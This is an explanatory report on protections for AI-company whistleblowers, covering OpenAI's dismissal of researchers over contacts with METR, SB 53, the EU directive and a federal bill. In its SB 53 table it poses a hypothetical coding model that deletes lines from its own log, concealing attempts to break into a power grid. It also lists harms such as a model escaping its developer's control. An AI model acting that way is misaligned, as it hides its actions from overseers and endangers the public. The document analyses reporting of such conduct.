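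### How an informal norm became a disciplinary matter

According to their letter, the three researchers followed the working norms of the time, and OpenAI had encouraged its safety staff to draw on independent experts. The Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, so the company was writing its policies as the work went on. People familiar with the investigation told the *Journal* that its scope caused friction. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. He had to build trust with METR before OpenAI had decided how open to be.

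An unwritten norm works only while everyone interprets it the same way. When OpenAI started looking for a leaker, investigators had to compare this informal contact with the written policies on sensitive information. Korbak regards disappearing messages as basic security because someone who steals the phone can't read them, but an investigator can't read them either and may suspect the sender of destroying evidence.

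OpenAI's statement that Signal "wasn't approved" could mean that a rule forbade it or that nobody had ever ruled on it. If a rule forbade it, the researchers took a risk they could have avoided. If nobody had ruled on it, OpenAI disciplined them partly for failing to guess that it wasn't allowed. OpenAI could resolve the question by publishing the rule and its date.

Anthropic has given its staff clearer instructions. When it announced METR's access to its systems in October, it told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures. With a rule like this, Korbak and Balesni would have known what they could share. They might still have lost their jobs, however, because OpenAI suspected a leak about model architecture, which Anthropic doesn't allow staff to share either.

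On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its work from inside. Under Apollo's agreement, an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance can contact the assessors, but OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read the company's Slack. OpenAI said assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

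Apollo also faces a limit on publishing what employees tell it. Under terms that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may use this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so the company can't suppress a claim in secret.

These rules make clear what staff may do, which the three researchers had asked for. They also prevent employees from having serious private conversations with Apollo's assessors. Wang fears that staff will now be too afraid to tell auditors what is really happening. A company needs to protect its secrets, but OpenAI could allow confidential conversations and restrict only what assessors publish.

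### What Congress did

On August 10, Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their security lapses, and he found both replies inadequate, according to his *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

He also led the October 29 letter, which contained 11 sets of questions. The lawmakers asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and to continue the company's pause on its most capable models until there was independent oversight.

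The lawmakers set a deadline of November 13, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply by early December. The lawmakers were in the minority party and could not compel one. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) explains that Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027, which gives them the power to issue subpoenas. A committee could then demand the findings of the leak inquiry, which would be more useful than another exchange of letters.

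### Resignation as a signal at Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, announced his resignation on February 9, 2026. In a public letter, he wrote that the world was "in peril" from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises. He added that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in an organisation under constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. Anthropic said it was grateful for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of all its safeguards.

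Sharma did not name a model, decision or broken rule, so Anthropic had nothing specific to answer. Two weeks later, the company dropped its pledge to pause training if its safeguards fell short. His letter did not mention that policy, so it is not evidence that the two events were connected.

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026, days after METR published a report on OpenAI's agents that he called "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment". He warned publicly that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. His warning concerned the whole industry, and the event that had most alarmed him happened at a competitor.

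Within days, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow its pace, which was the closest Anthropic's leadership came to responding. Coxon may have influenced him, but so may the Hugging Face attack or the letter calling for a slowdown that more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies had signed in July.

The podcast host Rob Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that public objections and resignations work because companies fear losing talented staff who decide their employer is in the wrong. This is plausible where a few hundred researchers are hard to replace. But staff who resign lose access to the evidence, and the company loses people willing to object. Outsiders also learn more from a resignation when it includes a claim they can check, as Leike's did about computing power, but confidentiality agreements often forbid disclosing such details.

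### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing something the law lists, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

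To be protected by SB 53, the employee must also report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A developer may not retaliate against someone who makes such a report, or use a contract to prevent one.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Each month, they must update the person who made a report on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing. This means the board does not have to rely on an executive to pass the information on.

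The table applies these rules to the evaluator in the invented company, whose coding model deleted lines from its own log.

| What happens | Does SB 53 protect the person? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| She tells the head of safety about the deletions in 3 of 200 runs | Probably not | Nothing yet links them to harm on a catastrophic scale |
| She finds that the deletions hid attempts to break into a power grid, and tells the attorney general | Probably | An unsupervised cyberattack could cause harm on that scale |
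| The company's published framework promises an investigation of any log tampering, none takes place, and she tells her manager | Yes, if her belief is reasonable | A large developer that ignores its own framework violates SB 53 |
| A marketing manager reports the same broken promise | No | He isn't a covered employee, though general California law may protect him |
| She sends the transcripts to METR or a newspaper | No | Neither is on the list of recipients |

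Staff have the weakest protection in the first case, where an early warning would do the most good. An evaluator who waits until she can connect the deletions to a catastrophe will be better protected from dismissal, but the model may already be in use by then. If the framework is vaguely worded, she would also have no broken promise to report.

The last case resembles the dispute at OpenAI. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He did not conclude that OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers. SB 53 might protect any conversations they also had with their managers about monitorability, but only if the researchers reasonably believed there was a specific catastrophic danger or a violation of the law.

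Employees also need to prove why they lost their jobs. Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This burden on the employer matters because companies can usually point to some other reason. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's rule on proof would probably not help her, because child-safety problems in a product rarely meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

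State protections for whistleblowers may not last. Wiblin says Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would cancel most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. He describes its effect on safety plans, testing and incident reports, but not on the whistleblower provisions in California's SB 53, so it is unclear what would happen to them.

### Europe and the federal bill

In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel through which people can anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report such breaches. A company that receives an internal report under the directive must acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months.

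The directive comes closer than SB 53 to the fourth principle in the right-to-warn letter. It protects people who go public after the authorities have failed to act in time, or when they have reason to believe the public faces imminent danger. But it covers breaches of the law, not every dangerous decision, and national courts in Europe enforce it. An employee in San Francisco can use the anonymous channel but would probably struggle to use the directive to challenge a dismissal there.

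The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025, and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, a procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

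The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They could report weaknesses that might let outsiders steal AI technology, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. Aschenbrenner's security memo would fit the first category well. The evaluator would also be better off than under SB 53, because she would not have to show a risk of 50 casualties. However, three odd runs may still not amount to a "specific danger".

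### What companies promise

Companies can protect staff beyond what the law requires. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, a few months after it withdrew the exit agreements. The policy provides an anonymous hotline, prohibits retaliation and confirms that staff may go to government agencies. The Preparedness Framework also allows employees to use the policy to raise concerns about how OpenAI carries out the framework, without having to identify a clear breach.

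Anthropic's anonymous channel is narrower, since it covers only the Responsible Scaling Policy. At Meta, reports go partly to executives, which gives employees less protection if those executives made the decision being reported. The Google DeepMind and Amazon frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored had nothing about how staff can raise concerns. Both companies are covered by general corporate codes of conduct, but a code written for fraud and harassment gives little guidance on a worrying test result.

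A written ban on retaliation also leaves the company to judge whether its own motives were retaliatory. OpenAI already had such a ban in force when it dismissed Wang, Korbak and Balesni, and it says it did not retaliate. The three had asked OpenAI's safety committees to circulate their letter among staff, but none of those committees has a published role in hearing appeals against dismissal.
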